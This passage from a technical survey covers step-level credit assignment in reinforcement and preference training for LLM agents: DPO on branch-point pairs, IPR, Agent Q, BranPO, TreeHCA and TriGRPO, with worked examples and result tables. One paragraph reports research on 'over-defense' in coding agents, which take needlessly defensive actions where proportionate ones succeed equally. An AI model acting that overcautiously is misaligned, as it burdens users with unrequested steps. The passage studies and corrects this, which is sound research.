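Most methods train on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which researchers introduced in 2023 to learn from human choices between whole answers. DPO compares the policy π with a reference model π_ref, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before training. If the shared prefix ends in state s, and the preferred and rejected steps are a⁺ and a⁻, the loss is:

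L = −log σ(z)

z = β × [log(π(a⁺ | s) / π_ref(a⁺ | s)) − log(π(a⁻ | s) / π_ref(a⁻ | s))]

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the setting β controls how far the policy can move from the reference before the loss flattens out. At the start of training the two models are identical, so z is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred step and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.63. Each update moves the policy in this direction:

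β × σ(−z) × [∇ log π(a⁺ | s) − ∇ log π(a⁻ | s)]

The prefix cancels out of this difference. The log-probability of the prefix and step together is the sum of their log-probabilities, and the prefix term is the same on both sides of the pair, for both the policy and the reference. Training therefore raises or lowers the probability of only the tokens after the branch point. If the pair instead consisted of two rollouts sampled separately from the prompt, nothing would cancel, and DPO would penalise every token of the failed rollout, as GRPO does.

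The loss depends only on the probability of the preferred step relative to that of the rejected one. If training halves the preferred step's probability and cuts the rejected step's to a tenth of its previous value, the loss still falls, even though the policy now takes the better step less often. Several methods add supervised training on successful examples to prevent this.

### Forming pairs from four candidates

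Suppose an agent samples four alternative steps, A to D, from one restored state and runs eight continuations after each. The continuations succeed 7, 5, 2 and 1 times, respectively. These results give six preference pairs: A over B, C and D; B over C and D; and C over D. Requiring a margin of at least three successes removes A over B and C over D, leaving four pairs.

| Step | Successes out of 8 | Estimated value | Value minus the mean of the four | Pairs won minus lost, no margin | Pairs won minus lost, margin of three |
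|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0.875 | +0.41 | +3 | +2 |
| B | 5 | 0.625 | +0.16 | +1 | +2 |
| C | 2 | 0.250 | −0.22 | −1 | −2 |
| D | 1 | 0.125 | −0.34 | −3 | −2 |

The six pairs reuse four estimates, so they are not independent evidence. If A's estimate was high by chance, all three of its pairs are affected.

Requiring a minimum margin between two steps' success counts makes it less likely that chance puts a pair in the wrong order. Suppose two steps have true success rates of 0.6 and 0.5. With eight continuations each, the better step gets more successes 56% of the time, the two tie 18% of the time, and the worse step gets more 25% of the time. Ties produce no pair, so 31% of the resulting pairs are backwards. Requiring a margin of at least three successes reduces that to 20%, but only 24% of comparisons then produce a pair.

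The margin is less effective against steps that make no difference, which seem to be the majority in mathematics. If two steps both have a true success rate of 0.5, sampling eight continuations from each produces a pair 80% of the time without a margin and 21% with one. Each of these pairs teaches the model a random preference. These preferences should partly cancel out over a large dataset, but they take up training that could have gone to informative pairs.

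### Single steps or whole suffixes

A pair can contain only the two alternative steps, or everything from the branch point to the end of each branch. Researchers call both "step-level" DPO, although the two methods assign credit differently.

When a preference pair contains single steps, the loss trains only the tokens in those two steps. The continuations are used only to rank the steps, so the first differing step is credited with its average effect on success. When the pair contains whole suffixes, the loss adds up the log-probabilities of every step the model wrote after the shared prefix. It gives the first differing step the same weight as the others, and training can lower the loss by changing later tokens while leaving that step almost unchanged.

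Suffix pairs also tend to depend on one result per side. In the five-step example above, changing the function's arguments left a 0.15 chance of success. Suppose a smaller fix from the same state would have left a 0.60 chance. If an experimenter runs one continuation after each change and keeps the cases where exactly one passes, the harmful change is on the preferred side in 11% of them. In those cases, the label is correct for the suffix as a whole, because it passed, but misleading about its first step. Ranking the two steps by their pass rates over eight continuations each would get the order wrong only about 1% of the time.

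*BranPO* treats its reinforcement-learning update on contrasting suffixes as closely related to this loss. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) proposes a compromise that compares groups of a fixed number of consecutive steps. Its analysis finds no bias in comparing suffixes, because they include all later rewards, while a shorter group leaves some out. Ranking single steps by their complete continuations avoids this omission, because the average already includes the later rewards.

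*Self-Explore* (Hwang, Kim et al., 2024) compares several of these designs on mathematics problems. Its method takes a wrong solution and has the model complete it four times from each step. The "first pit" is the first step after which all four completions fail, which is also the first step that Math-Shepherd's hard labels would mark 0. The rejected side of the pair is that step alone, and the preferred side is a randomly chosen correct completion that starts just before it and continues to the answer.

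Hwang and colleagues reject only the pit because the steps after it may be logically sound even though they build on a wrong number. They trained DeepSeek-Math 7B on four kinds of pair:

| Preferred side | Rejected side | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete correct solution | Complete wrong solution, no shared prefix | 74.83% | 34.92% |
| One step | One step | 75.74% | 35.76% |
| Whole suffix | Whole suffix | 75.89% | 36.82% |
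| Whole suffix | One step | 78.47% | 37.68% |

All three kinds of pair with a shared prefix beat pairs of complete solutions. Single steps and whole suffixes differed by only two problems on GSM8K, and the uneven design was best on both datasets. Part of its advantage over single steps probably comes from extra training on correct solutions, which is separate from credit assignment.

The improvement over supervised fine-tuning was larger, at 10 to 13 percentage points on GSM8K and 2 to 4 on MATH across three models. But that comparison also includes a round of training on the model's own correct solutions, so the 3.6- and 2.8-point gains over ordinary DPO in the table better measure the effect of using the pits.

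Running more continuations per step did not improve accuracy. With Mistral-7B, going from four continuations to 32 changed accuracy from 71.0% to 70.1% on GSM8K and from 17.5% to 17.1% on MATH. As with hard labels, a step with a small chance of success is less likely to count as a pit when more continuations are run from it. Steps that the model rarely recovers from therefore seem to be acceptable as rejected examples, even if it can sometimes succeed from them.

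### How much data step-level pairs save

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared the usefulness of wrong solutions with that of additional correct ones. They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new mathematics problems with solutions, and fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on growing amounts of this data. Training on correct solutions written by the fine-tuned model itself helped about as much as having twice as many problems. Adding wrong solutions through per-step DPO, with the same definition of the first pit, helped about as much as having eight times as many. Ordinary DPO on complete solutions barely improved as the number of problems grew.

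The eightfold saving is in the number of problems. Finding the pits also requires generating continuations, so the method doesn't necessarily save compute. The paper describes pairs in which the preferred side is a complete correct solution and the rejected side is the wrong solution cut off just after the pit. The two sides share only the problem, so sound steps before the pit don't cancel out, unlike in Self-Explore.

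Setlur and colleagues explain the gain by showing that this training is equivalent to reinforcement learning that weights each step by its advantage. Training only on correct solutions also reinforces any irrelevant or mistaken steps in them. Contrasting the solutions at steps from which the model cannot recover helps it unlearn those.

### Pairs for agents

#### Iterative step-level process refinement

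*Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2024) brought step-level pairs to agents. Its method, IPR, follows the first part of a successful GPT-4 trajectory, then lets the agent being trained take the next step and finish the task. To score the two versions of that step, a separate copy of the agent, saved after supervised fine-tuning, runs five continuations from GPT-4's step and five from the agent's.

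IPR forms a pair if the agent's step scores lower than the expert's by more than a margin and the agent's complete attempt also earned less than the expert's. The continuations are used only to choose where to compare, and the loss compares the expert's whole suffix with the agent's. IPR adds a DPO loss on complete trajectories and a supervised loss on the expert's trajectories, then repeats the procedure with the updated agent for up to four rounds.

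The margin was 0.5 for ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks graded pass/fail. With five continuations per step, the expert's step must lead by at least three successes. If both steps have a value of 0.5, this happens by chance 5% of the time. For WebShop, whose shopping tasks give partial credit, the margin was only 0.01, which would exclude little besides ties.

| Training of Llama-2-7B | WebShop | InterCodeSQL | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new | Average reward |
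|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.2 | 54.9 | 60.0 | 67.2 | 60.6 |
| ETO, DPO on complete trajectories | 67.4 | 57.2 | 68.6 | 72.4 | 66.4 |
| PPO with step rewards | 64.0 | 60.2 | 65.7 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| IPR | 71.3 | 61.3 | 70.3 | 74.7 | 69.4 |

IPR outscores ETO by an average of 3.0 points. The size of this lead is uncertain because each method's results are from its best round, and the WebShop and InterCodeSQL test sets have only 200 tasks each.

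#### Agent Q

Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Q*, built pairs from a tree search over web pages. At each page the model proposes several actions and ranks them by how useful they seem. The search then favours actions with high average results or few visits, runs each attempt to the end, and updates the averages back up the tree. An action's score combines the two sources:

Q = α × (average result in the search) + (1 − α) × (score from the model's own ranking)

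Putta and colleagues pair two actions taken at the same page if their scores differ by at least a threshold. Each score combines the average outcome from search with the model's rating of the action, so the rating can reverse the order that the outcomes suggest. Because the search favors promising actions, the averages do not measure how the policy would finish without search. The loss covers the agent's whole turn, including its written reasoning. Each action's probability is stored when the agent samples it, so training does not need to run a separate reference model.

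On WebShop, node-level pairs improved on DPO with complete trajectories by only 0.9 percentage points. On OpenTable, a live restaurant-booking site, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached 67.2% after fine-tuning on its own successes, 71.8% after further DPO on complete trajectories, and 81.7% with Agent Q. Putta and colleagues think OpenTable benefits more because its sessions are longer, averaging 13.9 steps compared with 6.8 on WebShop. But the two experiments also used different models, and GPT-4V graded the bookings, so length isn't the only possible explanation.

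Most of the paper's improvement, from 18.6% to 81.7%, comes from the first round of fine-tuning. The search and its node-level pairs can account for only the 9.9-point gain over trajectory-level DPO.

#### Later agent methods

*Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to single-step credit. It restores a simulated environment at selected points, samples three alternative decisions, and has the model continue from each with greedy decoding, always choosing the most likely token. Executable checks grade the final state, and DPO trains the model only on the turn where the branches diverge. Greedy decoding removes sampling noise from the continuations, but the resulting grades measure a step's value for a policy that never samples.

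The preference stage raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on τ²-bench, a test of simulated customer service, from 85.1 to 88.2, and its scores on two other tool-use benchmarks by 2.2 and 3.4 points. Supervised training on verified demonstrations had already added 30 to 36 points on each benchmark, so training on the pairs refined an already competent agent.

Some methods find pairs without running continuations. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) pairs an expert's action, as the preferred one, with a different action that the student proposes in the same state. It discards proposals that call the same tool as the expert with equivalent arguments, so the model doesn't learn preferences about formatting. Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, builds pairs from points where existing rollouts diverge. This gave only 161 pairs, and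 training on them raised the average reward over 375 τ²-bench tasks from 0.338 to 0.355, equivalent to about six more solved tasks. Tang tested 16 DPO configurations and describes the method as self-improvement within the benchmark, so the result is weak evidence about performance on new tasks.

### Tree-GRPO as preference learning

Ji and colleagues argue that Tree-GRPO's within-tree score already performs step-level preference learning. Their proof uses a node with two continuations. The policy chooses the winning one, which earns 1, with probability p, and the losing one, which earns 0, with probability 1 − p.

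For DPO, they leave out the reference model and set β = 1. The weight σ(−z) then simplifies to the probability of the losing continuation:

σ(log(1 − p) − log p) = 1 − p

For the within-tree score, they subtract the expected reward p but don't divide by the standard deviation. The winner's advantage is 1 − p and the loser's is −p. Weighting each by how often the policy samples it gives the average update:

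p(1 − p) × [∇ log p − ∇ log(1 − p)]

DPO's update multiplies the same bracket by 1 − p, so the two methods move the policy in the same direction by different amounts. When the winner's probability p is 0.01, DPO's weight is 0.99 and Tree-GRPO's is 0.0099. When p is 0.99, both weights are about 0.01. DPO can therefore make a large update on a rare success that is already in the dataset, while Tree-GRPO has to sample that success first.

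With only two possible continuations, any method that makes the winner more likely must make the loser less likely by the same amount, so the DPO and Tree-GRPO updates almost inevitably point in the same direction. The bracket equals ∇p / [p(1 − p)], so the DPO update is ∇ log p and the Tree-GRPO update is ∇p.

The proof also doesn't cover all of Tree-GRPO, which adds a between-tree score, divides by standard deviations, and compares each rollout with the average for its whole tree instead of the average at one node. The proof considers only two continuations, while real nodes have many possible ones, some of which share later steps. Both continuations in the proof are complete, so it connects Tree-GRPO with suffix pairs, not with pairs of single steps.

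### What an ordering leaves out

A preference pair records which step is better, but not by how much. In the worked example, A's success rate exceeds D's by 0.75 and C's exceeds D's by only 0.125, but DPO starts with the same weight on both pairs. The pair C over D also favours a step that succeeds only a quarter of the time. The two pairs that C loses outweigh this when all six are used, but not if C over D is the only pair kept. Subtracting the mean, as GRPO does, would give C negative credit directly.

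Preference pairs can in principle preserve the values. Putta and colleagues adapt a theorem from Setlur and colleagues, which requires step a⁺ to win against a⁻ with probability σ(Q(s, a⁺) − Q(s, a⁻)), where Q is the value under the best policy. Minimising the DPO loss then leads to the same policy as reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the reference:

π*(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / β)

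Always preferring the step with the higher estimate violates this condition. If two steps have values of 0.6 and 0.5, the better one should win only 52.5% of the labels. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy would then multiply the reference policy's odds of choosing the better step over the other by 2.7. But when each value is estimated from eight continuations, the better step wins 69% of the untied comparisons. If the same pair were labeled repeatedly with fresh estimates, minimizing the loss would require multiplying those odds by about 2,800.

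Sampling more continuations would make this worse, because the order of the branches would become more certain while the difference in value stayed at 0.10. Training normally stops long before such a limit, and most pairs occur only once, but the labels don't indicate that the difference is small.

If only the order is used, the estimates don't need the right scale. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) relies on this to replace repeated continuations with a sampling method that needs less compute and only has to compare candidates correctly. Verifier errors that only shrink the differences between values also preserve the true order.

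Pairs are also awkward when several alternatives are good. If A and B are both good ways to complete a task, a pair that ranks A over B teaches the model to avoid B. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) instead treats all the branches from a state as one set, with every successful branch as a positive example and no ranking among them. This keeps more variety but ignores differences in how reliably the branches succeed.

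When all candidates succeed equally often, outcomes give no basis for preferring one, even if people would. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) studies such states in coding agents, where a proportionate action and a needlessly defensive one are equally likely to lead to success. Its method, ForkDPO, uses a separate checker to determine which checks the agent still needs to make and which actions are excessive. It also builds pairs at points where the agent skipped a required check, so that the agent doesn't just learn to check less.

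### Pairs from an older policy

DPO can train on a stored dataset, which makes it simpler than reinforcement learning, but the pairs stay the same while the policy changes. A pair's ranking can go out of date because a step's value depends on the policy. If the agent in the five-step example learned to update the code that calls the function, changing the function's arguments might become better than the smaller fix, but it would still be the rejected step in the stored pair.

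IPR generates new preference pairs after each round but keeps the original scorer, so its later rankings are still based on how well the agent from the start of training would have finished the task.

Stored mistakes also become less relevant during training. Once the policy has almost stopped making the rejected step, lowering that step's probability further changes little, and the stored pairs don't include the policy's new mistakes. The ForkDPO paper cites evidence of a more harmful "squeezing effect", in which pushing down already unlikely answers shifts probability towards the model's most likely answer, which may not be the preferred one.

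Researchers therefore sample fresh pairs during training. *Agentic-DPO* draws new rejected actions from the student at the start of each round, and *Structured Multi-Level Modeling* resamples both sides of each pair with the current policy. ForkDPO samples both actions from the same model in the same state, which also prevents the model being trained from learning to prefer another model's writing style instead of the better decision.

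Even fresh pairs cannot compare actions that the policy never samples. In *Clearing the Fog*, Guan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on WebShop with existing methods and counted how often they left the current page to explore, by moving to the next page, going back or returning to the home page. These actions made up 0.11% of the total after training with IPR and 0.35% after ETO. The expert demonstrations also contained almost none, so neither side of a pair was likely to include one.

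Their method, SAFARI, compares the student's action with a reference action in the same state, taken from a stronger model prompted to explore and backtrack. A third policy, trained on demonstrations without backward moves, runs the continuations. This makes the results less variable, but it could undervalue a step that mainly lets the agent look around and then return. Guan and colleagues keep a pair only if the estimated values differ by more than a margin. They report average gains in task success of roughly 10% to 15% over earlier methods, but these gains include the effect of the new demonstrations as well as the pairs.

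## Choosing where to branch and how often

An experimenter with a fixed budget has to choose how many branch points to use, how many alternative steps to sample at each one, and how many continuations to run after each step. The total number of continuations is the product of these three numbers. With 64 continuations, the experimenter could compare two steps at 32 branch points, running one continuation after each step. That covers half the turns in a 64-turn session, but each comparison is very noisy. Comparing two steps at only four branch points allows eight continuations per step, but may miss the turns that mattered.

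### When the next step matters

Branches that all pass or all fail give no basis for preferring one step to another. If continuations from a state succeed with probability p, two of them have different results with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50% when p is 0.5, about 10% when p is 0.05 and about 2% when p is 0.01.

Different results don't prove that the next step mattered, because luck later in the session can also produce them. With pass/fail grading, the variance of the result splits into two parts:

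p(1 − p) = Var(Q) + mean of Q(1 − Q)

Here Q is the action value of the next step, and the variance and mean are over the steps the policy might take. The first part comes from the choice of step and the second from what happens afterwards. In the earlier tree example with values of 0.90 and 0.10, the choice of step accounts for 64% of the total variance, compared with 1% for values of 0.55 and 0.45. In both cases, half of all pairs of continuations have different outcomes, but only the first state is worth branching from.

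Measuring Var(Q) directly requires sampling several continuations after each of several steps, and a selection rule is supposed to avoid that much sampling. Researchers therefore use signals that take less compute to obtain.

### Random, uncertain and flagged states

Tree-GRPO uses the simplest rule, which is to choose branch points at random. If two of a session's 16 turns matter, two random branch points include at least one of them only 24% of the time. However, the choice doesn't depend on any results, so it adds no selection bias.

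*TreeRL* (2025), and BPO for agents, branch where the model is most uncertain about its next output. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

Entropy is 0.69 for an even choice between two options and 0.06 when one option has a probability of 99%. It takes almost no compute, but it measures how much the model's text might vary, not how much its success might vary. Entropy can be high just because the model is undecided between two wordings of the same search query. A model can also make a mistake with 99% confidence, and then entropy is low and new samples would nearly always repeat the mistake.

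Another method, SPARK, branches at states that the agent itself flags as critical. This can draw on the agent's understanding of the task, but the agent is unlikely to flag a mistake it doesn't detect.

Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues (2026) compared random and entropy-based branching in *TreeHCA*, using the same credit formula for both. When they trained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, exact-match accuracy was 47.5% with independent rollouts, 49.0% with random branching and 51.2% with entropy-based branching. Each result comes from a single training run. The scores are consistent with a 512-question test, on which entropy-based branching would have produced 11 more correct answers than random branching.

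Results from earlier branches can also guide the choice, as in OmegaPRM's binary search and SPROUT's use of verifier feedback.

### BranPO: branching near the end

*BranPO* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that rollouts for search agents should branch late, because an agent can recover from a poor start by rewording a query, or waste a good one by answering too soon or misreading its evidence.

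To test this, they fine-tuned two models on search sessions and gave them 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. They cut each rollout just before the final answer and ran 32 continuations from there, in which the agent could answer or keep searching. The share of questions that at least one of the 32 continuations got right was 10% to 25% higher than the share that a single continuation got right.

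The study shows that results can still change at the last step, but it doesn't compare this with an earlier cut. With an earlier cut, at least as many questions would have a success on average. Suppose a state with a 50% chance of success leads equally often to states with 90% and 10% chances. Two continuations from the earlier state include at least one success 75% of the time, compared with an average of 59% from the later states. The use of a judge model to grade the answers may also inflate the gain. If a judge has an independent 1% chance of accepting each wrong answer, it has a 28% chance of accepting at least one out of 32.

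The better arguments for late branching are that it takes less compute and assigns credit more precisely. A continuation from the last step may need only one turn, and when few steps follow the branch point, it is clearer which of them made the difference.

#### How BranPO spends its budget

BranPO first samples a group of complete rollouts. It grades answers by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference, and counts an answer as correct if it scores at least 0.8. How far back it branches depends on the group's average score:

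- If every rollout is perfect, it resamples only the last step of each, once.
- If the average is below 0.5, it tries two continuations from before the last step of each failed rollout, then two from one step earlier and two from one step before that. It stops when one succeeds.
- In all other cases, it goes back at most two steps, with two continuations from each, and stops when a result differs from the original.

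BranPO keeps a new branch only if its result differs from the original's. It then scores the shared prefix and the suffixes separately. The prefix's reward is the mean result of its retained branches, which BranPO compares with the rewards of other prefixes for the same prompt. It compares each suffix's result with those of all the suffixes for that prompt.

For example, suppose one of four rollouts passes. BranPO finds a failing alternative for the passing rollout, a passing alternative for one of the failures, and nothing for the other two. The prefix rewards are then 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, which become scores of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Passing suffixes score +1.41 and failing ones −0.71. The failed rollout with a passing alternative is no longer penalised for its early searches.

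Late branching can also teach an agent to keep searching when it already has the answer. When a correct rollout is longer than average, BranPO therefore resamples from its second-to-last response up to five times. If a shorter continuation is also correct, BranPO removes the unnecessary steps from the update.

#### Results on search tasks

Zhao and colleagues trained two models on questions that need longer searches and tested them on four datasets. A judge model graded the answers.

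| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.1% | 68.1% |
| Tree-GRPO, random branching | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| ARPO, entropy-based branching | 60.6% | 63.6% |
| AEPO, entropy-based branching | 62.4% | 65.0% |
| BranPO | 65.2% | 71.0% |

The earlier branching methods mostly did worse than GRPO, even though ARPO and AEPO had 16 trajectories per prompt and GRPO had eight. With shorter searches, BranPO's average exact-match score was 42.2%, compared with 38.9% for AEPO and 37.7% for Tree-GRPO. A BranPO training step took about as long as a GRPO step (429 seconds versus 439), because BranPO spent more time generating text but trained on fewer samples.

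These comparisons change both the credit formula and the branch points, so a test of different budgets gives more direct evidence about where to branch. The test used Qwen2.5-7B after a first stage of training and measured average F1 on three datasets.

| Continuations per branch point | Last step only | Up to two steps back | Up to three steps back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 53.6 |
| 4 | 53.1 | 53.7 | 53.8 |

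GRPO scored 50.7. With at most four continuations per rollout, running all four from the last step gave 53.1, while dividing them between two branch points gave 51.5. Going back further added only 0.7 points when four continuations were available at each point. These results support concentrating continuations on the last step, but rollouts in this stage had at most four steps, so three steps back was close to the beginning.

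#### Other kinds of task

On ALFWorld's household tasks, BranPO succeeded 93.6% of the time, compared with 77.6% for GRPO and 90.8% for GiGPO, which compares steps from states that separate rollouts happen to share. But this experiment doesn't show that results diverge late in household tasks, because BranPO could branch as early as a quarter of the way through a session. To limit computation in sessions of up to 50 steps, Zhao and colleagues divided each session into four segments and let BranPO go back through three of them.

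A search agent's last step is unusual because it has to combine everything the agent found. In the mathematics problems used to test VinePPO, less remained undecided near the end, so late continuations would agree more often. In the five-step coding example, resampling the last step could teach the agent to run the full test suite before submitting, but it would give no information about the harmful change two steps earlier. The late-branching result is therefore plausible for tasks that end in a difficult synthesis, but there is little evidence for it on other tasks.

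### Adaptive Monte Carlo Search: more continuations for uncertain steps

After choosing a branch point, an experimenter can decide how many continuations to run as the results come in. Adaptive Monte Carlo Search, which Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Dynamic*, use to label steps for a process reward model, works as follows:

1. It runs six continuations from the state.
2. It sorts them into three clusters by their length and by how confident the model was while writing them.
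3. It finds the cluster whose success rate is most uncertain and uses that uncertainty to decide how many more continuations to run.
4. It assigns the new continuations to clusters and repeats the previous step until the estimate is certain enough or the total reaches 32.

The final estimate averages the clusters' success rates, weighted by cluster size. This equals the fraction of all continuations that pass, so the clusters affect only how many continuations the method runs.

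States with estimated values between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20 continuations on average, while those below 0.2 or above 0.8 received about seven. This makes the standard errors roughly equal, at 0.11 for a value of 0.5 with 20 continuations and for a value of 0.1 with seven. With 16 continuations for every state, the standard errors at those two values would be 0.13 and 0.08.

Stopping early can also push estimates towards 0 and 1. From a state with a value of 0.20, the first six continuations all fail 26% of the time, and the method may then stop with an estimate of zero. In a simplified version that stops after six identical results and otherwise runs 20 continuations, the average estimate is 0.16 for a true value of 0.20 and 0.84 for a true value of 0.80. An experimenter can avoid this bias by using the first six results only to decide how many more continuations to run, and estimating the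 value from the later ones alone, but the estimate then loses the data from the first six.

The search also shifts from favouring rarely visited prefixes to favouring those with high estimated success rates and short continuations.

Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on about 200,000 solutions labelled this way. When it selected among complete answers by GLM-4-9B, accuracy averaged over four benchmarks was 31.7%, compared with 30.9% for a PRM trained on PRM800K and 30.2% for Math-Shepherd. In beam search, which keeps the best partial solutions at each step, the accuracies were 32.2%, 30.1% and 28.5%, in the same order.

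These results don't isolate the effect of adaptive sampling, because the PRMs were trained on different solutions. In addition, the training problems came from GSM8K and MATH500, and MATH500 is one of the four test sets. On Omni-MATH, which supplied no training problems, the lead over the PRM800K model was 0.2 percentage points for answer selection and 6.9 for beam search.

### TreeHCA: using the known answer

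Resampling from the policy rarely finds a good step that the policy seldom takes. Mukherjee and colleagues use the known correct answer to decide where to branch and which alternative to continue. Their method, TreeHCA, is based on the hindsight ratio:

hindsight ratio of step a = P(a | s, success) / π(a | s) = Q(s, a) / V(s)

A ratio below 1 means the step lowered the chance of success. In the five-step example, the harmful change has a ratio of 0.15/0.55 = 0.27.

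Calculating this ratio requires the same values that branching is meant to estimate, so TreeHCA uses a proxy. Before and after each turn, it appends an instruction to answer the question and measures the average log-probability that the model gives the tokens of the correct answer. The turn's score, δ, is the change in that average. If the typical token probability falls from 0.40 to 0.20, δ is −0.69. The proxy needs no continuations, but it suits only tasks with a short reference answer. It may also miss a turn that makes later progress possible without making the answer more likely.

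In the main experiments, TreeHCA starts with ten complete rollouts and adds branches in two rounds:

1. It selects up to six turns with the lowest scores.
2. It returns to the state before each selected turn, samples two new steps from the policy and runs their tool calls.
3. It picks one of the two, with probability proportional to e^δ, and continues it to the end. It also keeps the original branch.

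#### Correcting for the preference

Favouring steps with high scores inflates the estimate of a state's value. Suppose two equally likely steps have values of 0.20 and 0.60, so the state's value is 0.40. Their hindsight ratios are 0.5 and 1.5. Choosing in proportion to these ratios selects the better step 75% of the time, which gives an average result of 0.50 instead of 0.40.

Inverse weighting corrects this by multiplying each result by the policy's probability of the step divided by its selection probability. The weights are 0.50/0.25 = 2 for the worse step and 0.50/0.75 = 2/3 for the better one, which recovers the correct average:

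0.25 × 2 × 0.20 + 0.75 × (2/3) × 0.60 = 0.40

Mukherjee and colleagues prove that this kind of correction is exact when the method draws candidates from the policy and selects one with known probabilities. The proof doesn't cover TreeHCA's formula, which averages the retained branches with weights proportional to e^(−δ). The retained branches include the original one, which TreeHCA revisited because its score was low.

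A small example suggests the formula still helps. Suppose the policy is equally likely to take a step worth 0.90 or one worth 0.10, the scores match the exact hindsight ratios, and TreeHCA branches only after the worse step. The true value of the state is 0.50. In expectation, a plain average of the retained branches gives 0.64, while the inverse weights give 0.53. The remaining bias could be larger if the scores are inaccurate.

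#### Results

In the single-run comparison on HotpotQA, choosing branches by hindsight score gave 51.8% accuracy, about three more correct answers than choosing them by entropy. When the researchers replaced TreeHCA's weights with the entropy-based weights of another tree method, AT²PO, hindsight branching scored 49.6% and entropy-based branching 50.8%. This fits their argument that the sampling rule and the credit formula should match, but the differences are small for a single run.

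On four multi-hop question datasets, TreeHCA averaged 48.5% with Qwen3-4B and 50.3% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 47.6% and 48.4% for AT²PO. TreeHCA's standard deviations across three training runs were 0.75 and 1.27 points. Training took 9% to 11% longer than with AT²PO.

### TriGRPO: copying steps from known successes

Zhao and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud, a separate group from the BranPO researchers, proved the result in the first section about copying a step from a successful rollout. Their method, TriGRPO, applies it during training by storing the steps of rollouts that succeed on the current prompt. When another rollout reaches a matching state, TriGRPO copies the state, inserts a stored step and lets the policy continue from there.

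The proof assumes that the matching states are identical in everything that affects the outcome, including the environment, the history the agent can see and the number of turns left. It also assumes that the copied step is a random draw from the steps that lead to success in that state.

The published code meets these assumptions only approximately. In ALFWorld, it matches the task, the current observation and the available commands, but not the history. In search tasks, it matches the question and the earlier queries. It also ranks the stored steps instead of drawing one at random, giving priority to those from which the successful rollout finished in the fewest turns.

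This ranking can turn the guaranteed gain into a loss. Suppose the policy chooses equally often between a six-turn route that succeeds 80% of the time and a two-turn shortcut that succeeds 10% of the time. A random draw from successful rollouts would pick the longer route eight times out of nine and raise the chance of success from 45% to 72%. Once both routes have succeeded, TriGRPO's ranking puts the shortcut first, even though its chance of success is 10%.

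#### How TriGRPO assigns credit

An ordinary rollout gets a GRPO score plus a comparison with the average success rate in earlier training. That average combines results for the same task with results for the same type of task. Because of this comparison, a rollout can still receive credit when every rollout for the prompt has the same result.

A guided branch's credit is its own result minus that of the rollout it branched from, so the credit is −1, 0 or +1. It applies only to the steps the policy chose after the inserted one. The policy learns the inserted step by imitation, through a separate loss whose weight shrinks during training. The later steps can therefore receive credit for an improvement that the inserted step produced.

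#### Results

The ALFWorld results below are success rates on 128 tasks, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 72.9% | 77.6% |
| Tree-GRPO | 86.7% | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 87.6% | 90.8% |
| TriGRPO | 88.3% | 93.8% | 93.8% |

Each run's score is the best of 31 checkpoints measured on the same tasks, so the absolute figures are probably too high. Zhao and colleagues report that they trained all the baselines themselves. However, the 7B results for GRPO and GiGPO are identical to those in the BranPO paper for every type of task, which suggests that both papers took them from an earlier source. In a single run with a model from another family, TriGRPO scored 84.4% and GiGPO 87.5%.

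Most of the gain over GRPO comes from sources other than guided branching. With the 3B model, removing the comparison with earlier training lowered the score from 93.8% to 81.9%, while removing the credit for guided branches lowered it to 89.8%. A version without guided branches that combined the historical comparison with GiGPO's way of grouping states scored 89.5%. Guided branching therefore seems to add about four points, or five or six tasks.

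The complete method helped most on difficult tasks. The untrained 3B model attempted each of 128 held-out tasks 64 times and never solved 40 of them. On those 40 tasks, its success rate reached 70.6% after training with TriGRPO and 38.1% after GRPO. Both trained models worked without inserted steps during evaluation.

TriGRPO's lead was smaller on search questions. The 3B model averaged 38.3% on multi-hop questions with TriGRPO, compared with 37.6% with GiGPO and 36.8% with Tree-GRPO.

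### What guided branches estimate

If the policy continues normally after an inserted step, the success rate of those continuations estimates the action value of that step, not the value of the state where it was inserted. Suppose a policy takes the right step 10% of the time, succeeds 90% of the time after taking it, and always fails when it doesn't. The state's value is 0.09, but branches that start with the right step inserted succeed 90% of the time. Using 0.90 as the state's value would give the previous step far too much credit for leading there.

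Inverse weighting can correct this only if every step the policy might take has some chance of being selected. If a rule always inserts the same step, the samples provide no information about the others, so estimating the state's value requires separate, unguided continuations.

TriGRPO avoids part of the problem by leaving guided branches out of its historical averages, but it includes them in the group mean for ordinary rollouts. Suppose two of eight ordinary rollouts and all four guided branches succeed. Including the branches raises the group mean from 0.25 to 0.50. The score of a failed ordinary rollout falls from −0.58 to −1.00, and that of a successful one falls from +1.73 to +1.00. Calculating the mean and standard deviation from only the ordinary rollouts would remove this distortion.

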